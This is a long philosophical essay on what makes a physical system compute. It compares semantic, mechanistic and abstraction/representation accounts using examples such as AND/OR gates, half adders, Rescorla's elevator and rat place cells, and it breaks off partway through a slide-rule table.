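We need the OR grouping to explain how the device sorts its inputs into apples and oranges, while the AND grouping explains what the arm does. Shagrir infers that when the two groupings differ and we want to explain a task that involves representation, content determines which computation the system performs.

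This is persuasive for explanations of that kind, but it doesn't show that content has priority in general. Someone explaining the arm would have equally good reason to choose AND. Also, if a middle output represents an orange because oranges reliably cause middle outputs, a critic can say that this causal link settles the grouping and that the word "represents" adds nothing. Shagrir would reply that the critic has explained what the content consists in, so content still settles the grouping. The two sides may then agree on every fact and differ only over whether to call the causal link content.

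The three-level gate also supports the strong claim better than the gate in the two arm settings does. In his book, Shagrir accepts that many changes of content leave the computation unchanged. If low and middle represent green and high represents red, we can replace the colours with apples and oranges without changing which voltages belong together. The computation depends on which states share a content, because that determines the grouping. But the arm's two settings group the voltages in the same way, with high in one group and low in the other. By the book's standard, the change from "touched" to "untouched" looks like one that leaves the computation unchanged, and it is hard to see why it should turn OR into AND.

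### Egan's mathematical content

Frances Egan holds that computing states have mathematical content and that no other kind of content belongs in a theory of computation. As Shagrir describes her view, such a theory contains two mappings. A realization function groups physical states into symbols, or into their equivalents in a neural network. An interpretation function then assigns mathematical values to them, so we can say which mathematical function the system computes. In the half adder, the realization function groups voltages into high and low, and the interpretation function assigns the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to the states of the lamps. These numbers are the mathematical content. If the adder counts sheep, the sheep belong to what Egan calls a gloss, an informal commentary that helps people see what the computation is good for.

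The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment about two creatures with exactly the same inner workings. One lives among lakes of water, and the other among lakes of a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. A symbol in the first creature's head seems to stand for water, and its counterpart in the second's seems to stand for the other liquid. Some philosophers conclude that the two creatures are in different computational states. Egan says they are in the same one, because the same mathematical function describes both.

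Shagrir uses the arm to put Egan in a dilemma. If the theory has to distinguish OR from AND to explain the two settings, something outside the gate must determine its mathematical content, and ordinary content (touch on the left, touch on the right) is an obvious candidate. If the theory doesn't have to distinguish them, the gate's mathematical content plays no part in the explanation and looks like as much of a gloss as the sheep. Either result would be awkward for Egan, who holds that computational structures are "as real as written texts, maps and so on".

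In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan again answers that the two settings differ only in their causes and effects. In her view, saying that a high voltage represents touch neither explains the arm's behaviour nor determines what the gate computes, though the wiring may encourage us to describe it that way.

This reply deals with half of the dilemma. The wiring explains every movement without any mention of representation, but also without any mention of AND or OR. The reply doesn't explain why the theory should include the numbers 0 and 1 if the voltages are enough to explain the movements.

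An example of Rescorla's raises a further difficulty, because it applies to mathematical content itself. He imagines two physically identical machines in two societies, one of which writes numbers in base ten and the other in base thirteen. Each machine is supposed to find the remainder when the number written in register *a* is divided by the number written in register *b*. Both start with the numerals 115 and 20 and produce the numeral 15.

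| Numeral | In base ten | In base thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 115 | 187 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 15 (the machine's answer) | 15 | 18 |
| Correct remainder | 15 | 5 |

Dividing 187 by 26 leaves 5, so the second machine gets the wrong answer. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine carries out Euclid's method, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated divisions of this kind. Egan could answer that a theorist may read both machines in base ten, which gives them the same mathematical content. Duplicates then stay alike in content, but the theorist has chosen the base, and nothing inside the machines makes ten a better choice than thirteen.

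### Can form alone pick out the symbols?

Philosophers can try to avoid these disputes by defining symbols without mentioning what they stand for. The main attempt, by Stephen Stich, sets two conditions. The states that matter to behaviour must map onto types built by a grammar, and formal relations between those types must explain the behaviour.

In *The Language of Thought*, Crane (1990) illustrates Stich's theory with Alf, a man who eats an egg. We would normally say that Alf believes that eggs are wholesome, believes that this is an egg and wants to eat wholesome things. On Stich's theory, Alf has two "B-states" (roughly, beliefs) and a "D-state" (roughly, a desire). These map onto three formulas with no meaning, which we might write as XY, ZX and WY. One law of the theory could be that anyone with B-states XY and ZX and D-state WY will do WZ. We can state this law without saying that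 X means "egg", because it relies on the parts that the formulas share.

Crane asks how Stich knows which features of Alf's brain make something an X. Fodor had described formal operations as those we can specify without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. That description is too broad, because a brain state's chemical features also have nothing to do with meaning, and not all of them are syntactic. Crane thinks Fodor has a better answer, which is that the syntactic features are the ones that make thoughts about eggs interact with other thoughts about eggs, as they do in inference. But this answer first sorts states by what they are about, so Stich can't use it.

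Stich can reply that talk of eggs only helps us find the right states and can be dropped afterwards. Crane thinks this reply confuses two kinds of independence. We may well be able to describe how Alf's states affect one another without mentioning meaning, as Fodor expected, but it doesn't follow that the states could have this structure without meaning anything. Stich could also stop using meaning as a guide altogether, but Crane argues that the claim that the mind has syntax would then be empty. Anybody can invent shapes and rules for combining them and call the rules a grammar, but linguists have to discover which combinations are grammatical in a real language.

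Bontly made a similar objection in 1998, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a common complaint against syntactic accounts. If the objection is right, the syntactic account reduces to the semantic one, because nobody can identify the basic symbols without first saying what they mean.

I think the objection is much stronger against a language of thought than against simple circuits. Alf's brain has a huge number of features, and we have little idea which of them to treat as symbols until we know what Alf is thinking about. But the half adder with the delayed wire responds in one way to all voltages under 1 volt and in another to all voltages over 4 volts. An engineer could discover these two groups with a voltmeter, without knowing that anyone had used the circuit for sums.

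#### Searle on syntax and physics

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, would say that the engineer has discovered two groups of voltages but no symbols. He points out that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. Yet writers on computing describe computers made of water pipes, of cats and mice, or of pigeons that peck in the right order. Searle explains that a computer needs only states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and doesn't have to produce any particular physical effect. In his words, "syntax is not intrinsic to physics".

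In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle distinguishes this point from his better-known Chinese room argument, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese. He used the Chinese room to argue that symbols have no intrinsic meaning, and he now argues that physical states are not intrinsically symbols either.

The replies to Searle's wall therefore don't settle his deeper objection. Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that requires the right causal relations between states, would probably rule out the claim that the wall runs a word processor, but he thinks an observer would still have to treat the states as symbols. Hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise whatever anyone thinks about them, and Searle sees no comparable fact that could make a brain a digital computer.

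Searle is right that no voltage is a 1 by nature. But someone who takes the syntactic approach can give up the labels and keep the pattern, as with the AND/OR gate. It is a fact about a circuit that its output is high exactly when both inputs are high, just as it is a fact about a heart that it pumps blood, and a system of water pipes can share the circuit's pattern. The question is then whether such a pattern is enough for computing. Searle assumes it isn't, because he takes computation to be the manipulation of symbols and a symbol to be something that somebody uses as one.

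### How far does structure constrain interpretation?

A puzzle shows that a formal pattern can narrow down what its symbols mean much further than Searle's argument might suggest. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* adapts it from the philosopher John Haugeland. A system has 14 symbols, the letters *a* to *n*. It starts with a string of letters and adds one or more letters to the end. Suppose that each letter stands for one of the ten digits or one of the four signs of arithmetic. There are 14 × 13 × 12 × … × 1 ways of assigning them, which comes to 87,178,291,200. Here are three samples under three of those assignments:

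| Start | Added | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aka | ce | +6+ gives ×0 | 0 + 0 gives 24 | 7 + 7 gives 14 |
| bkfnb | b | −619− gives − | 1 + 5 ÷ 1 gives 1 | 3 + 6 ÷ 3 gives 3 |
| cgmami | egj | ×28+84 gives 025 | 26 × 0 × 8 gives 469 | 12 × 7 × 5 gives 420 |

Key 1 produces gibberish, and Key 2 produces proper sums with the wrong answers. Key 3 makes the answers right if we work from left to right, as a cheap calculator does, so that 3 + 6 is 9 and 9 ÷ 3 is 3. The Open University concludes that the rules of an interpreted system must preserve truth.

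We can find Key 3 by reasoning from the samples. The first one combines a digit with itself and gives a two-digit answer, so *k* must be plus or times. The third sample has no solution if *k* is times, so *k* is plus. Then *c* must be 1, because two equal digits add up to at most 18. Getting from a number from 10 to 19 to a three-digit answer in the third sample therefore requires multiplication. Trying the possible values of *a* leaves 12 × 7 × 5 = 420, and the second sample then gives *b*, *f* and *n*. The letters *d*, *h* and *l* never appear, so they can stand for 8, 9 and minus in any order, which means that six of the more than 87 billion possible assignments fit the samples.

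That restriction is severe, but it depends on our assumptions. If we follow the usual convention and divide before we add, 3 + 6 ÷ 3 is 5, and none of the 87 billion assignments fits. We also assumed that the letters described ordinary arithmetic. Key 2 doesn't work for addition, but it could be correct for some other operation that takes 0 and 0 to 24, just as the half adder with swapped lamps was correct for a different function.

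The full adder gives the right answer to every sum whether a high voltage means 1 or 0, so testing it on more sums would not show which interpretation was intended. Nor can arithmetic show whether the 7 in "7 + 7" counts sheep or apples. Once somebody has said that the symbols stand for numbers, structure can do a lot to determine which symbol stands for which number, but it does much less to determine what the symbols are about in the first place.

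### Do some computations represent nothing?

The most direct objection to the weak claim is that many machines seem to compute without representing anything. Rescorla describes an elevator controlled by four buttons (open, close, up and down). It has four states, since its door can be open or closed on either the first or second floor. A table specifies which state follows when each button is pressed in each state. Computer scientists use such tables as textbook examples of finite-state machines, yet most philosophers would deny that an ordinary elevator's states are about anything.

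Rescorla doesn't think that form is enough either. In his example, an engineer builds a stationary box with the same four buttons as the elevator. Pressing "up" sets off a red light inside, which counts as having moved to the second floor. The box has the same pattern of states as the elevator, but the architect who ordered it fires the engineer, because the program called for something that travels between floors. Being on the second floor is neither a formal property nor a matter of meaning. According to Rescorla, what a program requires depends on its instructions. The elevator's instructions mention doors and floors, whereas those for Euclid's method mention numbers, so only a machine that represents numbers can follow them.

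Shagrir replies that elevators and vending machines implement abstract machines without computing anything. He points out that rocks and stomachs also implement simple abstract machines, and that the word "computing" would be useless if that were enough. His reply is consistent, but it comes close to settling the question by definition, and computer scientists who accepted it would have to stop describing one of their standard examples as a computation.

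I think a better reply to Rescorla's elevator example starts with the control circuit. In the example, the state of being on the second floor is the elevator's actual location, which can't be mistaken. But a real control circuit keeps an electrical record of the floor, and if a sensor fails, that record may indicate the second floor while the elevator is stuck on the first. That looks like an error, and Shagrir associates the possibility of error with representational content. So the example may show only that the elevator as a whole represents nothing, even though the control circuit, the part we would most naturally call a computer, represents the floor.

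Piccinini bases his version of the objection on mathematics. Textbooks define what a Turing machine computes as a function from strings of marks to strings of marks, and the whole theory can be developed without saying what the marks mean. Shagrir compares this with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures how much information a channel can carry and ignores what the messages are about, though nobody concludes from this that they are about nothing. The comparison shows that a formal theory is compatible with the semantic view, but such a theory is just as compatible with Piccinini's view, since a channel can carry random letters as well as meaningful messages.

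A related worry is that a calculator responds only to voltages, not to what they stand for, so it would run the same way if we changed their meanings. Shagrir agrees, but distinguishes what drives a process from how we classify it. For example, a vending machine accepts a genuine banknote because of its size and printing, and would accept a perfect forgery for the same reasons, but we still classify the two differently because of where they came from. By the same reasoning, content can help determine how we classify a computation without causing anything to happen inside the machine.

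### Is computation still an objective matter?

If meaning comes from people, and computation depends on meaning, then what a laptop computes seems to depend on people too. Piccinini takes it to be an objective fact that a laptop computes, and regards this as a reason to reject the semantic view. Shagrir answers that computation needs to be only partly objective, in two ways:

- Every computing system has some computational properties that don't depend on observers. Which abstract machines a laptop implements is one example, even if its users supply the content.
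- Some computing systems, such as brains, may have only computational properties of this kind, because the content of their states may not depend on observers at all.

The half adder illustrated the point about systems whose users supply the content. The point about brains is a hope that will be justified only if brain states turn out to have content that nobody assigned to them. Searle's opponents can't assume they do when arguing that the brain is a computer.

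### Which representations, and what gives them content?

Not everything that handles representations computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of painting a picture and recording a speech, which few people would call computations. It notes that philosophers haven't agreed on how to distinguish computing from other ways of handling representations. Piccinini suspects that doing so requires a non-semantic notion of computation. If we define computing as handling representations the way computers do, we still have to explain how computers handle them.

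Shagrir tries to draw the line by adding a modelling condition. The relation between a system's inputs and outputs must mirror a relation between the things they represent. When a farmer uses a half adder to count sheep in two small pens, the toggles represent the number in each pen and the lamps represent the total. The lamps depend on the toggles in the same way as the total depends on the numbers in the two pens.

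This excludes a device whose outputs bear no systematic relation to what its inputs represent, but it again seems to count recording a speech as computation. The input to a tape recorder represents the sound in the room, and so does the magnetic pattern on the tape. The relation between the two mirrors the relation of each sound to itself. One could call this a trivial computation, or require the system to do more than copy. The second option describes what the system does to its states without mentioning their content, and Piccinini suspected we would need such a description.

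The semantic view also relies on the notion of content, which is itself in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of content into three families. Instrumentalists treat content as a way of talking that helps us predict and explain behaviour. Other philosophers think content is real and can't be reduced to anything else. A third group thinks it is real and reducible, perhaps to causal links between brain states and things in the world, but its members disagree about how the reduction should go. Fodor belonged to this group, and Crane quotes him as admitting in 1985 that "we have, as things stand, no adequate account" of how mental representations get their meaning.

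This is a small problem for a calculator, since we know well enough how its display came to stand for numbers, but it threatens to make a computational explanation of the mind circular. Many philosophers hope to explain thinking, which is about things, as a kind of computation. If computation already involves states that are about things, the explanation assumes what it was meant to explain. Shagrir admits that a computational theory of mind can avoid this circularity only by also explaining content in other terms. He doubts that this counts against the semantic view, because many researchers who describe the brain as computing already describe it as representing, and don't claim to have explained representation.

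He may be right about what those researchers do. But a philosopher who wants to use computation to explain how anything can have meaning needs a theory of content before accepting the weak claim. That philosopher therefore has a strong reason to look for an account on which a system can compute without its states meaning anything.

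## Can the function of the parts take the place of meaning?

The main defenders of the mechanistic account, Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, hold that a system computes when its parts have the function of computing, whether or not its states represent anything. Shagrir rejects the account but thinks it is probably the dominant view of physical computation. In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo wants to reverse the usual order of explanation and use computation to explain how brain states come to represent things.

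### Parts, functions and rules

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and arrangement produce some phenomenon. We explain how a heart moves blood by describing its chambers and valves, what each does and how they fit together. We can explain a half adder in the same way: its switches set voltages, its gates combine them and its lamps show the result. A functional mechanism also has something it ought to do. A heart ought to pump, so a heart that stops has failed. A hurricane also has parts that act together, but it doesn't fail when it dies down.

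Most functional mechanisms don't compute. According to the definition Shagrir quotes from Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015), a functional mechanism computes if one of its functions is to manipulate "vehicles" by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of those vehicles. A vehicle is a physical variable or one of its values, such as the voltage on a wire. The half adder's rule depends on whether each voltage is high or low, not on what metal the wires contain.

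Such a rule is "medium-independent", meaning that we can state it without naming any particular substance. This is why the half adder can be built with marbles as well as with electric currents. A device doesn't meet this condition just because it could be made of several materials. Searle's carburettor can be brass or steel, but we can't describe its job without mentioning fuel and air.

Piccinini's earlier definition required the vehicles to be strings of digits. That excluded analogue computers, which work with continuous quantities, and some neural networks. The later definition covers both.

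### Three filters

Each part of the definition is supposed to exclude something that doesn't compute:

| Filter | Requirement | What it should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The system has the job of processing vehicles by the rule | Rocks, planets, the weather |
| Independence from material | The rule concerns no particular substance | Digestion, cooking, cleaning |
| Rule | Inputs, perhaps together with internal states, determine outputs | Generators of truly random numbers |

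Shagrir doubts that the last two achieve much. A random-number generator does follow a rule of sorts, since it produces a digit whenever somebody presses the button. Ordinary computers also run programs that rely on chance, and Piccinini doesn't specify how much randomness is too much.

The second filter excludes digestion because digestion consists of chemical changes to particular molecules. But we could also describe the stomach as an abstract pattern of states, and this pattern would be as independent of material as the half adder's. Piccinini can reply that the stomach doesn't have the function of following this pattern, but that reply uses the first filter, not the second, to exclude digestion.

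One of Shagrir's examples shows that whether we call a system a computer depends heavily on its function. An artificial neural network solves the puzzle of placing n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. Each unit stands for a square, and active units suppress other units in the same row, column or diagonal until the network settles on a solution. A spin glass, a kind of magnetic material, can have the same abstract structure, with particles in place of units. Physicists borrowed the mathematics of these magnets to study such networks, yet they describe only the networks as computing and say the magnets merely settle.

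If the physicists are right, abstract structure isn't enough for computation. A mechanist can say that the network's function is to solve the puzzle and that the magnet has no function. Shagrir says the network's states represent the positions of queens and the magnet's states represent nothing. Both accounts explain why only the network would compute, so the example doesn't favour function over meaning.

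Shagrir also doubts that we would call the stomach a computer if some abstract feature of it, such as its points of equilibrium, helped an animal survive. A mechanist could answer that the feature helps only because of what it does to food, so its function still concerns a particular material. But the same reasoning applies to early visual processing, which seems to help an animal only because it detects the edges of real objects. Shagrir asks why its function should then be to compute a mathematical operation and not to represent those edges.

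### A calculator that gets a sum wrong

Functions do explain how error is possible, which a bare mapping can't. Suppose a calculator returns 5 for 2 + 2 and gets every other sum right. It perfectly implements a mathematical function that matches addition except in that one case. A mapping account gives no reason to call this a failure, since nothing in the mapping makes addition the standard. On the mechanistic account, the calculator's function is to add, and it fails to do so when it returns 5.

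Coelho Mollo describes miscomputation as computing a function g when the system's job is to compute f. For example, a half adder might have a fault that lights the green lamp whenever at least one toggle is on and never lights the red one. It then gives 1 as the answer to 1 + 1, so it computes OR when it should be adding. If a loose wire made both lamps flicker at random instead, the circuit would be malfunctioning but not miscomputing, because it would compute nothing.

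Wiggershaus (2023), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, separates two uses of "implementation". One concerns whether an artefact is correct, given the functions that people ascribe to it, and the other how an abstract computation relates to a concrete object. The faulty calculator implements something in the second sense, but it isn't a correct implementation of addition.

The semantic view can explain the same mistake, because the numeral "5" stands for five and the sum is four. The mechanist needs an explanation that doesn't mention numbers. Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* distinguishes addition over numbers from addition over numerals. Addition over numbers is the same function however we write the numbers. Addition over numerals is a different function for Arabic, Roman and binary numerals, because the input and output strings are different. On this view,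 the calculator went wrong because it should have produced the string "4".

That describes the error without mentioning what the string means, but it doesn't explain why "4" was the right string. The obvious explanation is that the manufacturer wanted a device that adds numbers, and "4" stands for four. So meaning may have helped give the calculator its function, even if it isn't part of the computation.

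### Can the device's own structure settle the matter?

The gate that computes AND or OR, depending on which voltage counts as 1, is a harder case because it isn't faulty. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that we can identify its computation without choosing between the two. He compares it with its mirror image:

| Inputs | Output of the original gate | Output of the mirror-image gate |
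|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| One at 0 volts, the other at 5 | 0 volts | 5 volts |
| Both at 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

Either gate could serve as an AND gate in some machine. But if we put both in the same machine, we can tell them apart by their voltages, whatever we call them. Dewhurst concludes that the physical structure identifies the computation and that "AND" and "OR" are further descriptions, which do depend on what the voltages represent.

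In *Rejecting the Received View*, an earlier conference paper, Dewhurst applies the same reasoning to two computers that are identical inside, but people use one to play chess and the other to predict the stock market. He says they perform the same computation. He wants to keep meaning out of the account of computation because he thinks it always depends on an observer. His example is a vending machine designed for American quarters that also accepts Panamanian coins of the same size and weight. An internal state switches on for either coin, and what it represents depends on facts such as which country the machine is in.

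The example shows that these facts lie outside the machine, but not that they depend on an observer. A vending machine stands in a particular country regardless of how anyone interprets it. Dewhurst would need a further argument to show that representation always requires somebody to assign it.

#### Shagrir's first reply

The main problem with Dewhurst's view is that physical structures are never exactly alike. A gate that works at 5 volts differs from one that works at 6, and the marble machine differs from both. Dewhurst admits that his argument might imply that no two systems ever perform the same computation. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter, just as heart experts decide which features to include when they compare two hearts.

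Shagrir answers that experts can only select from properties the systems have. If each system has just one computational property, its complete structure, then two systems with different structures share no computational property for the experts to select. If a system also has simpler computational properties, such as computing AND, then experts can select one of those and ignore the rest. But Shagrir's argument for the semantic view started from this claim, that we may classify a system by one of the several abstract machines it implements.

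Coelho Mollo avoids part of the problem by using the functional pattern to identify a computation and the physical details to explain how a particular device carries it out. We can replace the voltages with labels for groups of inputs that the device treats alike, and say that the output is A if both inputs are A, and B otherwise. A 5-volt gate, a 6-volt gate and a gate that uses water pressure can all have this pattern.

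Dewhurst's mirror-image gate does too if A stands for 0 volts instead of 5. When each gate is on its own, this version therefore counts the two as performing the same computation, even though a voltmeter would show different patterns. That seems acceptable, since the gates differ only in which voltage plays which part, and they count as performing different computations once they have to share one set of labels.

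Gates with three voltage levels are a harder case. According to Shagrir, Coelho Mollo accepts that a two-level device and a three-level one never perform the same computation, because the extra level lets the second do more. That position is awkward when applied to the batch of sensors in which a few turn out to distinguish a third level that their job doesn't require. Shagrir also says that scientists explain how a circuit does addition by saying that it computes AND and XOR, and that this explanation is just as good if the circuit has finer structure.

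A mechanist could reply that the sensor's function determines which differences count. If that function requires only two values, the third level is as irrelevant as the colour of the casing. This reply is natural for anyone whose account centres on function, but it means that the device's structure alone no longer determines what it computes. Shagrir's first reply therefore succeeds against Dewhurst and means that Coelho Mollo must rely more heavily on function, but it doesn't show that the function has to involve meaning.

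### What the surroundings can settle

Piccinini accepts that we sometimes have to look outside the device, though only as far as parts such as a computer's keyboard and display, or an animal's sense organs and muscles. But as in the earlier example of the arm that moves a little on a middle voltage, we may have to group the movements before we can use them to group the voltages.

Fresco's "long-arm" version of the mechanistic account extends the function into the environment. In his simplified example, part of a rodent's brain receives one signal about hunger and another about visible food, and its output makes the animal forage. A hopping mouse does best to forage only when it is hungry and can see food. A golden hamster, which stores food in its cheek pouches, benefits from foraging when either condition holds. Fresco concludes that the part computes AND in the mouse and OR in the hamster.

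As he describes them, however, the two parts respond differently to the same combinations of signals, so their internal structure would already distinguish them. For a real case of ambiguity, we need the same gate in both animals. Suppose its output is high only if both inputs are high, and that evolution has wired it up as follows:

| | Mouse | Hamster |
|---|---|---|
| First input high | Hungry | Not hungry |
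| Second input high | Sees food | Sees no food |
| Output high | Forages | Stays put |
| Overall behaviour | Forages if hungry and food is visible | Forages if hungry or food is visible |

Each animal's needs now explain why the same gate has different wiring around it. We could still use 1 for "not hungry" and "stays put", as we could with the touch sensors, but a description of what makes the animal forage fits the function better.

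Fresco also applies his account to the gate with three levels. He imagines a howler monkey that stays on the ground, climbs partway up a tree or climbs to the top, depending on its hunger and how much food the tree has. He groups the two climbs together because both are movements, which makes the computation OR. The monkey stays on the ground only if it isn't hungry and the tree has little food.

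He calls this only a partial answer, because one of the combinations isn't very plausible biologically. The grouping also depends on what exactly the function is. If it is to get any food at all, a short climb belongs with a long one, since leaves grow lower down. If it is to reach the fruit at the top, a short climb belongs with staying on the ground, and the computation is AND. To choose between these groupings, we need a more exact account of the function than "finding food".

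Fresco, Artiga and Wolf develop the same approach in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*. They appeal to distant functions of this kind only when they are needed to determine what a system computes.

#### Has content come back in?

Shagrir thinks that facts about a system's surroundings will ultimately favour the semantic view. If these facts always pick out the same computation as content does, they may simply explain what content is. If they sometimes pick out a different one, he thinks that scientists who want to explain how a system recognises things will use content to identify the computation. Dewhurst raises a similar worry about Piccinini, since some philosophers already explain representation in terms of function.

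Fresco argues that the answer depends on how much a theory requires for something to count as a representation. On an undemanding theory, a state whose function is to respond to food represents food. Stricter theories require an animal to track the same thing through several kinds of evidence, such as sight and smell, or to keep recognising it as the distance and the light change. The part of the rodent's brain in Fresco's example needn't do either, so on these theories it represents nothing, even though its function involves the outside world.

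Shagrir's second reply therefore succeeds only on a fairly undemanding theory of content. If it does succeed, the mechanist can no longer claim to do without content, but can still explain how content determines which computation the system performs. That could be enough for someone who wants to explain meaning in other terms, provided that the theory of function doesn't itself rely on meaning.

### Miłkowski's case for combining the two

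Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, argues that mechanists can include content in their explanations. He points out that we can't use a semantic account to determine what an isolated gate computes either, because if we know nothing about how a system uses the gate, we don't know what its voltages represent.

The rest of the circuit may help to decide between the labellings. Suppose a machine often has a NOT gate in front of one input of the ambiguous gate. Under one labelling, the combination computes "not p, or q", which is the standard "if p then q" of logic. Miłkowski suggests that this would support that labelling. The support is weak, since under the opposite labelling the same combination computes "not p, and q", which is also a useful function. Miłkowski also says that such questions take a lot of experimentation and may have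 no answer.

His main example comes from research on rats. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded the activity of up to 250 place cells, brain cells that respond to an animal's location, while rats searched for food in an open area. Each rat had a home location that stayed the same for a day and changed the next. During bursts of activity lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds, the cells produced sequences that matched paths from the rat's current position, often towards home. The rat then took one of those paths.

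Miłkowski says the function of these cells is to represent future paths. That description limits which computational models are plausible, because a good model has to use the code that the experimenters found. The causal mechanism explains how the cells represent paths, so the semantic and causal parts of the explanation support each other.

The example shows that scientists can combine the two kinds of explanation, but it doesn't settle whether all computation needs content. Miłkowski allows that a computer can process gibberish, so he rejects the weak semantic claim. He also accepts that content can help determine the computation when representing is part of a mechanism's function. That puts him closer to Rescorla, who thinks content matters to some computations, than to Piccinini, who thinks it matters to none.

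### Where do functions come from?

If function is to replace meaning, we need to know what gives a system its function. The main proposals have quite different consequences:

| Proposal | Source of a function | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Piccinini | A stable contribution to the goals of organisms | There are no computers without organisms |
| Miłkowski | A process that selects parts as instances of a type | Organisms aren't strictly necessary |
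| Coelho Mollo | A history of selection or design | Two identical systems can differ in whether they compute |
| Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes | The intentions and beliefs of designers and users | Brains have no such functions |

The goals in Piccinini's account include survival, which is objective, and subjective goals such as wanting to know a sum. Miłkowski instead relies on an idea from the philosopher Ulrich Krohs. A resistor is in a radio because the design calls for a part of that type, whereas no process puts grains into a rock to fill a role. This explains, without mentioning anybody's goals, why the rock has no function.

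Coelho Mollo accepts that whether a system computes depends partly on its history. On his view, if an exact copy of a calculator formed by accident, it wouldn't compute, even if it gave the same answers, because it would lack the original's history. Piccinini rejects historical theories partly because he thinks a system can compute even if its abilities arose spontaneously. Both positions are awkward. Coelho Mollo's makes computation depend on facts that can't affect what the device does now, and Piccinini's makes the accidental calculator's status depend on whether it helps an organism.

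An alternative to functions is to make computation depend on the perspective of whoever is explaining the system. Coelho Mollo argues in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that such views either end up making computation independent of perspective or become implausible.

In organisms, natural selection can give parts their functions without anyone assigning them, though critics argued in 2026 that mechanisms depend on observers too. But selection may not settle what a part's function is. Coelho Mollo discusses a toad that snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving spots, which are usually insects. The toad's circuit could have the function of responding to insects, to food or to dark spots, and its evolutionary success is consistent with all three.

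This uncertainty matters less to computation if we count the signals from the eye as the inputs, because a fly and a pellet that produce the same signal require the same output. On a long-arm account, the inputs can be things in the environment, so a toad that snaps at a pellet has miscomputed if its function concerns insects, but not if it concerns dark spots. This is a reason to prefer Piccinini's narrower boundary wherever it is enough to determine what is computed.

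#### Is a designer's purpose an interpretation?

Artefacts get their functions at least partly from people. Coelho Mollo thinks the functions of any future artificial system with real intelligence would almost certainly also depend, directly or indirectly, on the purposes of its designers and users. An opponent could then say that the mechanistic account has only moved the interpreter from the end of the process to the beginning.

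Miłkowski suggests that functions are less arbitrary than interpretations because a user can be wrong about them, for example by believing that PowerPoint is a word processor. He makes the same point about Rescorla's identical machines in the base-ten and base-thirteen societies. The official definition of Scheme, the programming language in Rescorla's example, allows only ten decimal digits, and base thirteen needs thirteen. So the base-thirteen society has misunderstood the language, and the machine hasn't made a mistake.

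But Miłkowski concedes that the example works if we change the base to eight, which needs no extra digits. The numeral 100 would then stand for sixty-four in one society and a hundred in the other, and we couldn't tell from the notation alone which was correct. He concludes that a mechanism's function can depend on how people use it, and that this use can involve meaning.

However, a purpose isn't always an interpretation. An engineer who wants an arm to move when something touches it can build the gate and the sensors without treating any voltage as a symbol. The purpose is a movement, and we can check whether the arm moves without asking what anything stands for. A calculator's manufacturer, by contrast, wants "4" to appear after "2 + 2" because of what those marks mean to the people who read them. The manufacturer is therefore an interpreter in the full sense, even if the calculator then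 works without one.

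## Must someone be using the system?

According to abstraction/representation theory, a calculator that works without an interpreter isn't computing. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues proposed the theory in *When does a physical system compute?* (2014) because people were describing slime moulds, soap films and early quantum machines as computers, and there was no agreed way to check whether they were. They define computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process.

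### An experiment in reverse

An experiment in physics starts with a physical thing. Suppose a physicist throws an apple upwards at a known speed, calculates its height after one second from an equation, and compares the result with the measured height. Calculating and measuring the height correspond to the two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right in the square of physical and machine states. The two heights only have to agree closely enough for the experiment's purpose. A student's assignment can tolerate a larger error than the search for a new particle.

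Once the equation has passed enough tests, someone who trusts it can calculate the height without throwing anything. Someone who is computing does the throw and skips the calculation. Isaac, the pupil in Shai's essay, has an equation to solve, so he throws the apple and measures its heights instead of doing the algebra. On this theory, Isaac computes with the apple, while an identical throw in a game of catch isn't a computation. If Isaac were throwing the apple to find out whether apples obey the equation, he would be doing an experiment.

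Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, add engineering to the comparison:

| | Starts from | Aims at | If the two routes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A physical thing | An accurate description | Change the theory |
| Engineering | A specification | A physical thing | Change the device |
| Computing | An abstract problem | An abstract answer | Change the device |

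### What the theory requires

For a physical system to compute, Horsman and colleagues require:

1. a theory of the device that people have tested in relevant situations and trust
2. an encoding for setting the device's first state and a decoding for reading its last one
3. at least one physical operation that leads from input states to output states
4. a square that closes, within the accepted tolerance, in the situations where people will use the device
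5. something that does the encoding and decoding, in other words an interpreter

They insist on a tested theory because a decoding is only as reliable as the theory behind it. In 2011 a team of physicists announced that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The team had read the wrong arrival times from their detector because a cable in their apparatus wasn't connected as they believed.

The theory and the mappings also have to be in place before the system runs. Horsman and colleagues complain that people often start a process in some substance, measure the substance at the start and the end, and then choose a computation that connects the two measurements. Anyone who needs the final state to decide which computation took place hasn't used the system to predict anything. This requirement excludes Putnam's rock, because he assigned a program's run to it after the event.

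Fletcher (2018) points out in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory* that the theory resembles the semantic approach but is not a version of it. The theory requires representation, but only of mathematical objects, as Egan's view does.

### A slide rule, an empty room and an alien machine

A slide rule has two scales on which the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to that number's logarithm. We can analyse it in the way that Horsman and colleagues analyse the Difference Engine, Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator:

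| Part of the cycle | Multiplying 20 by 3 on a slide rule |
|---|---|
| Theory | Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, and the scales keep their length |
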